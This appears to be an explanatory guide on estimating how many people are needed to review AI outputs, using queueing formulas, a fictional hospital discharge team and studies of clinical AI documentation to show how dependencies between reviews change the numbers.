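# How many people are needed to review AI outputs when the reviews depend on each other

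## What has to be staffed, and how reviews come to depend on each other

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, reject or stop what it does. Organisations rely on it where a wrong output could do real damage. For example, clinicians sign off AI-written medical summaries before these enter a patient's record, and auditors verify AI-written financial reports. In *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, Lin and Zhang (2026) give both as examples of checks that regulation, professional standards or risk management demand. They also point out that AI systems produce outputs much faster than people can read them. Organisations therefore have to decide how many reviewers to employ.

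The usual way to estimate review work is to multiply the number of outputs by the minutes each one takes to review. This works if the reviews are independent, but in many teams one reviewer's decision changes what another has to do.

### What counts as oversight

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre. It defines human oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, usually while the system is running, to reduce risks sufficiently. Whether oversight works depends on four conditions explained earlier in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024). The overseer must have an action available that would avert the harm (causal power), know that the harm is coming and which action would help (epistemic access), be able to carry out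 the action (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions).

Hiring more people mainly gives reviewers more time, which matters most for epistemic access. It does little for authority or motives. A reviewer who has two minutes for a document that takes six minutes to review may have full power to reject it but never find out that she should. Langer and colleagues include time and resources among the things that oversight requires. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example about an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, in which the time allotted to reviewing the tool's outputs is part of how the hospital organises oversight.

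Gaube and colleagues also separate oversight into layers. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient works in the real-time layer. Developers who watch for declining accuracy over many patients and compliance officers who enforce rules work in other layers. The staffing problem here concerns the real-time layer. The basic unit of work in that layer is the review, in which one person checks one AI output and approves, corrects or rejects it.

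### The discharge team

A single example will carry the calculation. It is fictional, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

A hospital uses an AI system to draft five documents for each patient who is going home: a summary of the stay, a medication list, a letter to the patient, a referral and a follow-up plan. These five form a case, meaning a set of AI outputs about the same matter. Twelve patients leave every hour, so the system produces 60 documents an hour, and reading one takes six minutes on average. The documents also depend on each other. If the medication list is wrong, the patient letter is wrong too, because it tells the patient which medicines to take.

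Two assumptions keep the example simple. First, people review all of the discharge team's documents. Other organisations may let some outputs through unread, which is why *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, treats the share of output that a human must still inspect as the commercially relevant quantity, ahead of accuracy. Second, the reviewers do nothing but review, though real teams may also give them other work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that specialised supervisors may step in sooner when a chat goes wrong, while staff who also handle their own chats do better on the ones that AI cannot take.

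### Load, utilisation and backlog

Load is the amount of review work that arrives per hour, measured in reviewer-hours. If sixty documents arrive each hour and each takes six minutes to review, six hours of work arrive every hour, a load of 6. Specialists in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, call this unit the erlang.

Utilisation is the load divided by the number of reviewers at work. With eight reviewers, the discharge team has a utilisation of 6/8, or 0.75, and each person spends about three quarters of the hour reviewing.

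The backlog is the work that has arrived but isn't finished. The new backlog is the old backlog plus the items that arrived minus the items done, and it never goes below zero. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) applies this rule to problems that AI coding agents pass to human developers. If the discharge team had only five reviewers, it would finish five hours of work each hour while six arrived. The backlog would grow by one reviewer-hour, or ten documents, every hour, and 80 documents would be waiting after an eight-hour shift. Measuring the backlog in hours is safer than counting documents, since ten long referrals take more work than ten short letters. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that must review AI output in high-loss fields, measures both arriving work and backlog in the review time that submissions actually take.

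A load of 6 requires more than six reviewers because documents arrive unevenly, and a reviewer who sits idle for ten minutes cannot save that time for the next rush. With only six, each rush adds to the backlog and the team never has enough spare time to clear it fully, so over a long enough period the backlog grows without limit. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, state that average demand must stay strictly below capacity in a workflow where people check AI drafts.

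Waits can also be long when a team runs just below capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo's formula for the average wait includes the factor utilisation divided by one minus utilisation, which equals 3 at a utilisation of 0.75, 9 at 0.9 and 19 at 0.95. The formula treats the whole team as a single server, so it shows how waits rise with utilisation but doesn't give the waiting time for eight separate people. Still, the discharge team clearly needs more than six reviewers, and the first estimate of how many more assumes that every review is independent.

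### Three pictures of the same work

That pretence is the simplest picture of review work. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) uses a version of it for the human side of its model. Items that the AI system should not decide alone join one queue, the next free expert takes the next item, and the time one review takes doesn't depend on the time another takes. This describes fraud alerts on unrelated credit cards reasonably well, but it would treat the discharge team's work as 60 unrelated documents an hour.

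A sequence of steps is more realistic for many workflows. In Lin and Zhang's model, AI workers produce outputs, a language model that screens them (an "LLM-judge") may reject some, and people decide on the rest. Whatever fails goes back to the AI workers for another attempt. When the AI workers are the bottleneck, extra screening lowers the number of finished tasks, because redoing outputs rejected by mistake takes up capacity that new tasks need.

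But each item still moves along the line independently. In Lin and Zhang's model, a failure sends back only the item that failed. Bartolucci and Vivo likewise assign later repair work to the task that contained the error. In their simulated example, half an hour of checking and a 15% chance of later repair add up to about 0.85 hours of human attention per task. A model like this can count repairs accurately and still leave out the discharge team's problem, where an error in the medication list means a second reviewer has to spend more time on the letter.

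In the third picture, several reviews are open at once and affect one another. One reviewer has the medication list, another has the letter, and a third has already approved the summary. A team can sometimes avoid this by bundling related items into one review. In *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, for instance, tests and documentation are reviewed together with their code. The discharge team could likewise treat each patient as one 30-minute review. The reading load would stay at 6 (twelve patients at half an hour each), and one person would handle most of the effects between documents. Bundling stops helping once a case needs expertise that no single reviewer has, or grows too large for one sitting.

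### Why concurrent reviews are not yet interdependent

Reviews are concurrent when they are open at the same time, and interdependent when the result, timing or effort of one changes another. People easily confuse the two, which leads to staffing estimates that are too high or too low.

Whether two reviews depend on each other is separate from whether they are open at the same time. A reviewer might have letters open for two patients whose cases are unrelated, and pause the first while she waits for a laboratory result. The result has no bearing on whether the second letter is right, so the reviews are concurrent but independent. Reviews done at different times can still be dependent. For example, a reviewer approves a medication list at ten in the morning, and a colleague who opens a letter at two in the afternoon finds that the list contains a drug the patient stopped taking last week.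 The colleague then has to reopen the first review, although the two were never open together.

Langer and colleagues describe a case where the distinction is harder to see. One person remotely oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which send requests for help when they meet a critical situation. Requests interrupt the overseer's other work, and several may arrive at once. If two vehicles are stuck in different streets for different reasons, the overseer has a concurrency problem. If a flood has stopped both, answering one request may settle the other, and more requests will probably follow.

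A reviewer with several items open at once needs time to recover the context of each item when she comes back to it, and the calculation should include this switching time. A team can reduce it by letting people finish one item before they open the next, but a wrong medication list will still make the letter wrong.

In any shared queue, a slow review delays everything behind it, so reviews affect each other in a loose sense. Formulas for independent items already account for this delay. Here, "interdependent" refers only to effects that those formulas leave out.

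### Five links between reviews

Five kinds of link account for these effects in the discharge team, and a team may have several of them at once.

1. Some outputs must agree. The summary and the medication list both give the dose of a blood thinner. If the doses differ, at least one document is wrong, and a reviewer who reads only one of them may have no way to notice.

2. Some outputs need approval in a fixed order. The follow-up plan sets dates for blood tests that depend on the medicines, so nobody can sensibly approve it before the medication list. A free reviewer doesn't help while the list is still waiting.

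3. A correction can reopen other outputs. A reviewer removes a drug from the medication list ten minutes after a colleague approved the patient letter. The letter now needs a correction and a second review.

4. Some reviews need several people. A referral that involves a high-risk medicine might require a doctor and a pharmacist to look at it together. Two free doctors cannot start without a pharmacist.

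5. One cause can send many items to review. Someone discovers at noon that the AI system has been misreading a unit of measurement since eight o'clock, and every document with that unit needs another look.

Agreement, order and reopening come from the documents themselves, and would remain even if the hospital had a reviewer available for every page. Enough spare people could handle joint reviews and common causes. These two are on the list because the simple formula assumes that each review takes one person and that reviews arrive separately, so a team sized by that formula will not have the spare people.

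Wang and Rachev model one form of the common cause, which they call reliability drift. The AI system slips into a state where it makes more errors, so the same risk score now means a higher chance of a mistake. The cautious response is to send more items to the same number of people. In the discharge team, people already read every document, so drift would show up first as a surge in corrections, and then as the return of documents that reviewers had approved before anyone noticed the drift.

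### Short waits and caught errors

The discharge team needs to know how many reviewers it takes to keep waits short and still catch errors. To work that out, it needs one standard for waiting time and another for catching errors.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, offers a usable limit on waiting. Human review comes too late if the expected wait is longer than the time in which somebody can still undo the action without unacceptable harm or expense. For a medication list, a natural deadline is when the patient leaves the ward.

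Errors are harder to track than waiting times, because a team can shorten its queue by reading less carefully. *Flow-by-Flow* describes overload as an "invisible collapse of review quality". *Fighting Fire with Fire* describes the same pressure at academic journals, which either accept longer delays or relax their standards as reviewing capacity fills up. Bartolucci and Vivo show that standards can fall even when reviewers aren't lazy. In their model, a reviewer checks a draft only if its risk of error is above a threshold, and the threshold rises as time becomes scarce. When they made risky drafts more common in one numerical example, the threshold rose from about 11% to about 33%, so drafts with a 25% chance of error went unchecked. Real reviewers may hold their standards for longer than the model's rational reviewer, or drop them sooner, but the result is enough to show that a short queue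 is weak evidence of good oversight.

Most of the mathematics for this problem is old. Bartolucci and Vivo credit the mathematician Lajos Takács with introducing queues in which finished work returns for another round. Wang and Rachev cite an early theory, from 1969, of when a busy system should turn work away. Lin and Zhang cite studies of rework from the 1980s and 1990s, many of them about factories. Theory on jobs that occupy several people at once is more recent. *On the Optimal Control of Parallel Processing Networks with Resource Collaboration* (2020) builds on a 2015 proof by Gurvich and Van Mieghem.

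Most studies that treat the review of AI output as a staffing or queueing problem date from 2025 and 2026. *Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems* (2026) cites several recent papers on people and AI sharing a queue, and *Learning When to Automate* (2026) adds another, about a human agent who can serve only one queue at a time while a chatbot takes part of the work. Lin and Zhang, Bartolucci and Vivo, and Wang and Rachev all use mathematical models. A manager can use these models to identify which quantities matter, but the minutes and error rates have to come from the team's own records.

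## Calculating a first number as if every review stood alone

The baseline estimate is the staffing number a team gets by treating every review as independent. Planners usually reach it in six steps:

1. Count the outputs that the AI system produces in an hour.
2. Multiply by the share of outputs that people review.
3. Multiply by the average minutes per review and divide by 60. This gives the load.
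4. Decide how long an output may wait for a reviewer.
5. Find the smallest number of reviewers that keeps waits within that limit.
6. Divide by the share of paid time that people spend available for review, because breaks and meetings take up the rest.

For the discharge team, the first three steps give a load of 60 × 1 × 6 / 60 = 6. The arithmetic is simple, so most mistakes at this stage come from wrong inputs.

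### Choosing the inputs

The number of outputs should come from the busiest hour of the day. *Workload forecasting for a call center* (2010) notes that calls in the peak hour can run well above the daily average. If most patients go home before lunch and the busiest hour brings 80 documents, the load is 8, and a team of eight has no slack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limits on review load per reviewer, per time period and per level of risk. Separating the levels of risk also helps with the estimate, since a large number of quick checks can hide a shortage of people for the difficult ones.

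The share of outputs reviewed can change the answer more than anything else. It is 1 for the discharge team, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and people read about 50. If one transcript took six minutes to read (an invented figure), those 50 would take five hours a week, while reading every flagged transcript would take 10,000 hours. A staffing number therefore means little without the rule that decides which outputs people see.

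The minutes per review should cover the whole job. *Flow-by-Flow* divides a review into identifying what kind of statement an output makes, judging it, and responding, for example by writing a reasoned rejection. A planner who times only the reading will leave out the response. *Flow-by-Flow* also requires that the number of outputs multiplied by the time per review stay within the reviewer time available "at the required depth". If it doesn't, the ratio of available time to required time shows the shortfall. With five reviewers, the discharge team would have a ratio of 5/6 and could keep up only by skipping some documents or by spending five minutes on each instead of six.

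*Flow-by-Flow* calls this constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, but cites evidence from patent offices that reviews get worse when reviewers have less time. When a promotion cuts the hours allotted to each application, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average.

When the minutes are measured also matters. If reviewers check less when time is scarce, as they do in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, timings from an understaffed month will be too short, and a planner who uses them will make the rushed pace permanent.

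### Why six reviewers are too few

If the hospital had unlimited reviewers, so that every document got one immediately, six would be busy on average. But if documents arrived at random, more than six would be busy about 39% of the time. A team of exactly six would fall behind in those periods.

The Erlang C formula turns this into waiting times. It assumes that items arrive at random and independently, that review times vary widely (many short reviews and a few long ones), and that the next free reviewer takes the item that has waited longest. van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, give the formula in a survey of the mathematics. Write a for the load and s for the number of reviewers. Then calculate two quantities:

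A = aˢ / s!

B = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aˢ⁻¹/(s−1)!

Here s! means s × (s−1) × … × 1. The probability that a new item has to wait is

P = A / (A + (1 − a/s) × B)

and the average wait, counting the items that don't wait at all, is

P × (minutes per review) / (s − a).

With eight reviewers and a load of 6, A is about 41.7 and B is about 300.1. Since 1 − 6/8 is 0.25, P is 41.7 / (41.7 + 75.0), or 0.36. The average wait is 0.36 × 6 / 2, or about 1.1 minutes. The same calculation for seven and nine reviewers gives the other rows below, and a standard extension of the formula gives the last column.

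| Reviewers | Utilisation | Documents that wait | Average wait | Documents that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.86 | 61% | 3.7 minutes | 12% |
| 8 | 0.75 | 36% | 1.1 minutes | 1.3% |
| 9 | 0.67 | 20% | 0.4 minutes | 0.1% |

*SARC* applies the same formula to the cases that AI agents pass to human operators. In its worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager, and the system refuses the order if nobody answers by then. *SARC* also points out that the rule for passing cases to operators and the number of operators must be set together, because sending more cases raises the load.

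Suppose the hospital adopts the same ten-minute limit. *SARC* compares the limit with the average wait, which seven reviewers would keep comfortably under the limit. But about seven documents an hour would still wait longer than ten minutes. An eighth reviewer would reduce that to fewer than one an hour. A ninth would cut the average wait by about 40 seconds, which is hard to justify when patients take much longer than that to leave the ward. The baseline for the discharge team is therefore eight reviewers.

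### The square-root rule

Planners who don't want to calculate factorials can use a shortcut:

reviewers = load + m × √load

The multiple m depends on how much waiting the team will accept, and a larger m means shorter waits. The formula uses the square root because random arrivals make the amount of work in progress fluctuate by roughly the square root of the load. For the discharge team, the load is 6 and √6 is about 2.4, so an m of 0.8 adds about 2 reviewers, for a total of eight.

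The rule is most useful for seeing what happens as a team grows. If ten hospitals of this size sent all their documents to one shared team, the load would be 60. If planners kept the same two spare reviewers and hired 62 people, about 72% of documents would wait. If they kept the same proportion of spare reviewers and hired 80, hardly any documents would wait, but 20 people would be idle at any given moment. The square-root rule with the same m gives 66 people. About 35% of documents would then wait, almost the same as for the small team, and the average wait would be about 20 seconds.

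van Leeuwaarden and colleagues explain why the proportion stays so steady. As the load grows, the probability of waiting settles at a value that depends only on m. For an m of 0.8 that value is about 31%, against the 36% that Erlang C gives for the eight-person team. The shortcut is therefore slightly optimistic for small teams, where it is worth using the full formula.

### From reviewers to paid staff

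All eight reviewers have to be available, but nobody is available for every paid hour. If 70% of paid time goes to review duty and the rest to breaks, meetings and training, the team needs 8 / 0.7 = 11.4 people, which rounds up to 12 people on the payroll for each hour the team covers.

In each covered hour, the hospital then pays for 12 hours of work. About 3.6 go to breaks and meetings, 6 to reviewing documents, and 2.4 to waiting for the next document. Those 2.4 hours keep the average wait for a review near one minute, so cutting the team because people review for only half of their paid time would make that wait longer. The calculation also assumes that people take their breaks at different times. A weekly meeting that everybody attends leaves no reviewers for that hour, even though average availability is still 70%.

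### Adding up minutes without a queue

Many organisations skip the waiting formula. They list each type of work, multiply its volume by a standard time, add the results and divide by the hours one employee has available. The World Health Organization (WHO) teaches health-service managers a method of this kind in its *Workload Indicators of Staffing Need (WISN) User Manual, 2nd edition*. According to WHO, businesses had long used the principle before health services adopted it in the late 1990s.

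Trebbi, Barlattani and colleagues (2026), in *Activity-Based Algorithm for Translating Observed Outpatient Activity into Specialist Working-Hour Requirements*, work through this calculation for heart clinics in the Italian province of L'Aquila. They multiplied the 44,039 procedures done in 2019 by the time the local health authority schedules for each type, which gave about 12,720 hours a year. Dividing by a nominal working year of 1,872 hours gave 6.79 full-time specialists. But specialists also take leave, train and do paperwork, which leaves fewer hours for clinics. For the same patients and procedures, the requirement rose to 8.75 specialists with the Italian health ministry's reference figure of 1,454 clinic hours a year, and to 10.60 with 1,200 hours.

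Trebbi and colleagues also raised and lowered all procedure times by 20%, which gave nominal requirements of 8.15 and 5.44 specialists. They warn that these results are not validated staffing standards, partly because scheduled times may differ from actual times.

An additive method accounts for the amount of work but not for its uneven arrival. For the discharge team it would give 6 / 0.7, which rounds up to nine people on the payroll. On average 6.3 of them would be available, so utilisation would be 0.95 and waits would be long. The method suits clinics better because they can even out arrivals by booking appointments. A team that checks AI drafts as they appear can't do this, so it should treat the additive result as a measure of workload and still calculate the waiting time.

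### When reviews pass through a line of stations

Some teams divide a review into steps. Suppose the discharge team splits its six-minute review into a four-minute check against the patient's record and a two-minute final approval, with different people doing each step. The first step has a load of 4 and the second a load of 2, so the total is still 6.

The slowest station limits the whole line. If the hospital puts four people at each station, the first can finish 60 documents an hour, exactly as many as arrive, and its backlog will grow without limit. The final approvers can handle 120 documents an hour but will never receive that many. You couldn't detect the first station's backlog from an overall utilisation of 0.75.

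A better split puts five people at the first station and three at the second. The Erlang C formula, applied to each station, gives average waits of 2.2 and 0.9 minutes. The combined wait is 3.1 minutes, nearly three times as long as when any of the eight could do the whole review. The staff and the amount of work are the same, but someone who is free at one station can no longer help at the other.

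The number of items that reach the human station can also depend on what happened earlier in the line. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* simulates AI agents that pass more problems to human developers per finished piece of work as technical debt (shortcuts in the code that make later work harder) builds up. A team that measures arrivals in the first month and keeps using that figure will end up with too few developers, even if the agents never work faster.

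### What the baseline assumes

The formula for eight reviewers depends on five assumptions, and the discharge team breaks all of them to some extent.

The formula assumes that items arrive separately, but the AI system drafts five documents for each patient. If all five arrive at once, the load is still 6, but the average wait with eight reviewers rises from 1.1 minutes to about 5.6. For about 80% of these groups, too few reviewers would be free to start all five documents immediately, and for nearly half of the groups, none would be free. Even without such groups, arrivals may vary more than the formula allows, as some of the studies in *Workload forecasting for a call center* found for telephone calls. Surges with a common cause are more extreme and need a separate plan.

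The average effort per review stays fixed, but a small error in estimating it affects waits much more than the load. If reviews take 10% longer than expected, the load rises from 6 to 6.6 and the average wait more than doubles, to 2.4 minutes. If they take 20% longer, the wait is 6.3 minutes. Less variation between reviews would shorten the wait, which would be roughly half as long if every review took exactly six minutes.

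Each reviewer finishes one item before opening the next. The formula doesn't include switching time unless the planner adds it to the minutes per review.

The baseline assumes that finished items don't come back, so it counts each of the discharge team's letters only once, even if a correction elsewhere reopens it. *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016) gives the square-root rule for nurses, but it is about services where the same customers return for more attention.

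This calculation assumes that each item needs only one reviewer and that any reviewer can do it. The first assumption is wrong for a referral that needs a doctor and a pharmacist together. The second is wrong if only three of the eight reviewers are qualified to check medication lists. Those three then form a separate, smaller team, and they can have a long queue while their colleagues have nothing to do.

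Call centres have long used Erlang C, but it has limits even there. Robbins, Medeiros and Harrison, in *Does the Erlang C model fit in real call centers?*, compared its predictions with a simulation that relaxed many of its assumptions, and found significant errors. For example, the formula ignores callers who hang up. Each one shortens the queue for everyone else, so ignoring them tends to make the predicted waits too long. AI drafts don't leave the queue on their own, so a review team shouldn't expect its waits to be shortened this way.

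### One operator for ten robots

A robotics experiment shows how useful the simplest version of the calculation can be. In *Reverse to Advance*, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on tasks such as fitting a disk over a rod. The robot practised by putting the disk on and taking it off again, which reset the scene for the next attempt. When a reset failed, a person had to restore the scene. This took 21 seconds of the person's time during 2,472 seconds of robot practice on the disk task, and 42 seconds during 1,365 seconds of practice on a task with test tubes.

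Qiao and colleagues then estimated how busy one person would be with ten robots. They divided the intervention time by the practice time and multiplied by ten, which gave a utilisation of 8.5% for the disk task and 30.8% for the test tubes. Two other tasks fell in between. They state that they did not run an experiment with several robots, and that the averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

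The warning matters even at 30.8%. If the robots failed at random, roughly three alerts in ten would come while the operator was busy with another robot. If one fault stopped several robots together, the average would be no guide. Qiao and colleagues suggest staggering the robots' schedules and pausing only the robot that needs help, though they haven't measured whether this works. The average is probably good enough for deciding whether one person could look after ten robot arms, since a paused arm loses some practice time and harms nobody, but it would not be good enough for ten vehicles in traffic.

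### When the baseline is enough

The baseline is adequate when items are unrelated, arrive one by one, need one person each and rarely come back. A team that checks AI-drafted replies to unrelated customer emails may come close to this if it calculates separately for busy and quiet hours. If only two customers in a thousand write back about a reply, the planner can safely leave those returns out of the calculation.

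An existing team can also test the baseline against its own records. With eight reviewers and 60 documents an hour, about a third of documents should wait, and the average wait should be close to one minute. If the recorded average is five minutes, at least one assumption is wrong, and the planner should find out which one before hiring a ninth reviewer. If the delay comes from a shortage of pharmacists, for example, hiring a doctor would not help. Short waits are harder to interpret, because reviewers who skim also keep the queue short.

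## Finding and measuring the links between reviews

When waits are longer than the baseline predicts, the planner has to find out which links between reviews cause the extra work. A dependency map shows which reviews in a case can affect each other, and a time study shows how many minutes those effects take. Drawing the map first helps, because people who start with the time study tend to time whatever their software already records.

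### Drawing the dependency map

The people who do the reviews can usually draw the map on one page:

1. List the outputs in a case.
2. Find the facts that appear in more than one output. For each fact, choose the output in which reviewers settle it and mark where else it appears.
3. Mark which outputs need approval before others.
4. Write down who may approve or correct each output, and which outputs need two people.
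5. Write down what the outputs have in common, such as source records, templates, prompts and the version of the AI model.

El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, recommend a similar exercise for research studies. Before a study begins, researchers should record the model and prompt versions and name the role that may approve, correct or stop the system's work.

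For the discharge team, the shared facts might look like this:

| Fact | Settled in | Also appears in or affects |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines and doses | Medication list | Summary, letter, referral, follow-up plan |
| Diagnosis | Summary | Referral |
| Appointment dates | Follow-up plan | Letter |

Five documents form ten pairs (5 × 4 / 2), but the table contains only six that need checking. For example, the summary and the letter both name medicines, but if each matches the medication list, they also match each other. With twelve patients an hour, the team makes 72 comparisons instead of 120. The difference grows with the number of documents. Twenty documents form 190 pairs, but 19 comparisons would be enough if one document settled every shared fact.

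This shortcut makes the medication list more important. If the list is wrong, the other four documents can all agree with it and also be wrong, so somebody has to check the list against the patient's record. The same problem arises when documents share a source. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at UCI Health in California, where an AI tool drafts notes from recorded conversations. Some drafts had attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. Another included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy, because a nurse had come into the room. If all five discharge documents were drafted from one such recording, comparing them with each other might not reveal the error.

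The map also shows how soon a document can be ready. The letter uses dates from the follow-up plan, which depends on the medication list. If the team reviews these three documents strictly in order, at six minutes each, the letter will take at least 18 minutes. A planner who expects about seven minutes (the review plus the baseline wait) might wrongly blame the delay on a shortage of staff.

Common inputs are easy to leave off the map because nobody reviews them. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a case at UW Health, an American health system, where the accuracy of diagnosis coding fell from 79% to 35% around the time a note template changed. Staff who monitored the system had to redesign the template and retrain clinicians. Wang and Wang warn against expecting a drop this large elsewhere, but the case shows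 why the map should include each template, with a line to every document that uses it.

### What to time

Many organisations already track average handling time, the mean number of minutes somebody has an item open. This average can hide re-reading. Suppose one reviewer approves a medication list after six minutes and a colleague approves the letter after another six. Someone then notices a drug that the patient no longer takes, and the reviewers reopen both documents for two minutes each. The system has now recorded 16 minutes over four openings, so the rework has lowered the average from six minutes to four, even though it raised the total time spent on each document to eight.

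The planner should add up all the minutes that people spend on a document until it is finally closed. A document is closed when reviewers have approved every document affected by a correction and the new versions have replaced the old ones. This calculation requires a log of the case, the document, the reviewer, the time of each opening and approval, and the reason for each reopening. Without the reason, the planner can't tell a correction from a planned second signature or a reviewer coming back from a phone call.

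The time from correction to closure needs to be measured separately from working time, since two minutes of work can take two hours to finish if the right colleague is busy. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) reports both times for 14 American emergency departments. Clinicians typically spent about 19 minutes editing an AI-drafted note, but the average note was finished about 21 hours after the decision to admit the patient or send them home. Editing time determines how many people a team needs, while completion time shows whether notes are ready when somebody needs them.

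### Watching people and reading logs

Unlike logs, direct observation can capture work away from the screen, such as a call to the ward about a dose. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues (2026) had a trained observer follow 20 emergency physicians for one shift each. The observer had a fixed list of tasks on a tablet and pressed a button whenever the physician changed task. If a physician did two things at once, the observer recorded the one that seemed to have most of the physician's attention.

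The physicians spent about a third of their shifts at a computer. Henreid and colleagues then checked the record system's logs for up to 48 hours after each shift and found a median of 1.3 more hours of computer work. The logs covered this later work, which the observer would have missed, but not the phone calls and conversations. The observations date from 2019 and come from one hospital, so they are more useful as a model for a time study than as a source of numbers for AI review. *Measurement of clinical documentation burden among physicians and nurses*, a review of the field, found only two studies that combined methods in this way.

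Anyone who uses logs also has to decide how long a gap in activity must be before the reviewer counts as inactive. Henreid and colleagues used a minute or more. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* reports that measures from Epic, a large supplier of record systems, used a threshold of five seconds. If a reviewer reads a summary for 40 seconds without touching the mouse, all of that time counts as work under the one-minute rule, but most of it counts as idle under the five-second rule. Only 34 of the 58 studies of active use in that review explained how they defined active use.

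Some definitions of working time leave out the work that reviewers do. Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, timed junior eye doctors in Freiburg as they wrote discharge letters with and without AI suggestions. They excluded any time after the last keystroke, so that a phone call with the editor open wouldn't count as writing. The timer also stopped when the doctor moved to another page of the record. These rules are reasonable for measuring writing speed, but they would be a poor way to time reviewers, who may read a whole letter, look up two facts and type nothing.

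A team can check its logs by watching a few reviewers for an afternoon and comparing the observed times with the logged ones. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* made this comparison for 101 clinic visits. The logged and observed times matched closely on average, but less closely for individual visits. The observers recorded the physician logging in at only 76 of the visits, while the logs covered all 101.

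### What hospitals have measured

There is little evidence from hospitals on how long it takes people to review AI outputs. El Arab and colleagues searched five databases up to September 2026 for studies of AI agents and related systems in nursing, and included 28 reports. They found that human review was often presented as a safeguard but "rarely measured as work". Only four reports covered live or prospectively assessed workflows with patients, and many of the others studied classroom tools, past records or robots in laboratories. El Arab and colleagues didn't formally assess the risk of bias, and some of the reports came from the same research groups. The lack of measurements doesn't show that checking takes more time than the AI saves.

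Even the studies that measured time left out parts of the work. In one of the four patient workflows, an AI system phoned patients before a procedure, and a nurse had to review and sign off every call. The researchers used the gaps between signatures to estimate the nurses' time at 8.9 minutes, compared with the 20 minutes that nurses reported for the usual preparation. But they excluded gaps of 40 minutes or more. Some of those were probably breaks, but nurses may have spent others on the hardest cases. In another trial, an AI system interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, and the consultation took 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41. The specialists also had to review the AI system's report, and the trial did not give a total time.

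Wang and Wang's short review covers 12 deployments of a wider range of hospital systems, including tools for scheduling and for drafting notes. They chose studies that described work left over after an AI system was introduced, and they don't claim to have found every relevant study, so we can't estimate from these 12 how common such work is. The studies gave much better evidence about who does the checking than about how long it takes or what it costs.

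One of their examples comes from UCI Health, where clinicians made 1,804 word-level edits to AI-drafted notes from 200 patient encounters. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted these edits in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, using software to compare the drafts with the final notes of 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. They deliberately sampled notes that contained edits, so the average of nine edits per note would be lower if the sample included drafts that clinicians left alone. The study did not measure how long the edits took.

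### Why edits are not hours

Those edits would take 45 seconds per note at five seconds each, or nine minutes at one minute each. The edit count doesn't help a planner choose between these figures, and Wang and Wang warn against converting edits into labour hours without timing them.

The number of changed words is also a poor measure of effort. In one edit at UCI Health, a clinician changed "due to" to "likely due to", which added one word but may have required thinking about the diagnosis. Turning a long paragraph into a list changes many words but may need little thought. A draft with no edits still takes time to read.

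Kashiouris and colleagues found a similar gap between typing and time. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note when they used AI, but editing time was about the same when the researchers compared notes by the same clinician with and without AI. The clinicians chose when to use the tool, so the two sets of notes may have differed in other ways. Still, a planner who had counted only characters would have expected shorter editing times than the researchers found.

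Assumed reading speeds have the same weakness. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that reading 44,589 AI-generated words would take 3.1 hours. That may be fair for reading alone, but it includes no time for looking up a dose in the patient's record.

Edit counts are more useful for the dependency map. Guo and colleagues grouped the UCI Health edits into 713 passages. About 40% of these involved tests, procedures or other orders, and 27% involved medications. A hospital with similar results should first look for facts about orders and medications that appear in more than one document.

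### Running a pilot when there are no data

Borrowing an average from another hospital instead of timing the team's own work is risky, because published times differ so much. Editing an AI-drafted note took 55 seconds on average in *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a study of an orthopaedic office. *For the record*, a review of AI voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, gives an average of 4.5 minutes from simulations. At 60 documents an hour, the load would be 0.9 with the first figure and 4.5 with the second. The notes, the tools and the standard of checking also differ between settings.

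A short pilot is better if the planner records the range as well as the average. In *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Arens, Ngo and colleagues, 2025), doctors took an average of 54 seconds to correct an AI-written summary, with a standard deviation of 63 seconds. Since no correction can take less than zero seconds, a spread that wide means some took more than twice the average. OpenAI has since withdrawn the early model used in the study, but current drafts can also mix easy and difficult cases.

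Suppose the discharge team times 40 reviews and gets an average of six minutes with a standard deviation of four. The uncertainty in the average is roughly 4 / √40, or 0.63 minutes. Doubling this gives the usual 95% range, so the true average probably lies between 4.7 and 7.3 minutes. With 60 documents an hour and eight reviewers, the Erlang C formula gives an average wait of about 11 seconds at the low end and nearly eight minutes at the high end. A planner who records only the six-minute average would miss that the pilot is still too small to show whether the team would be comfortable or badly stretched.

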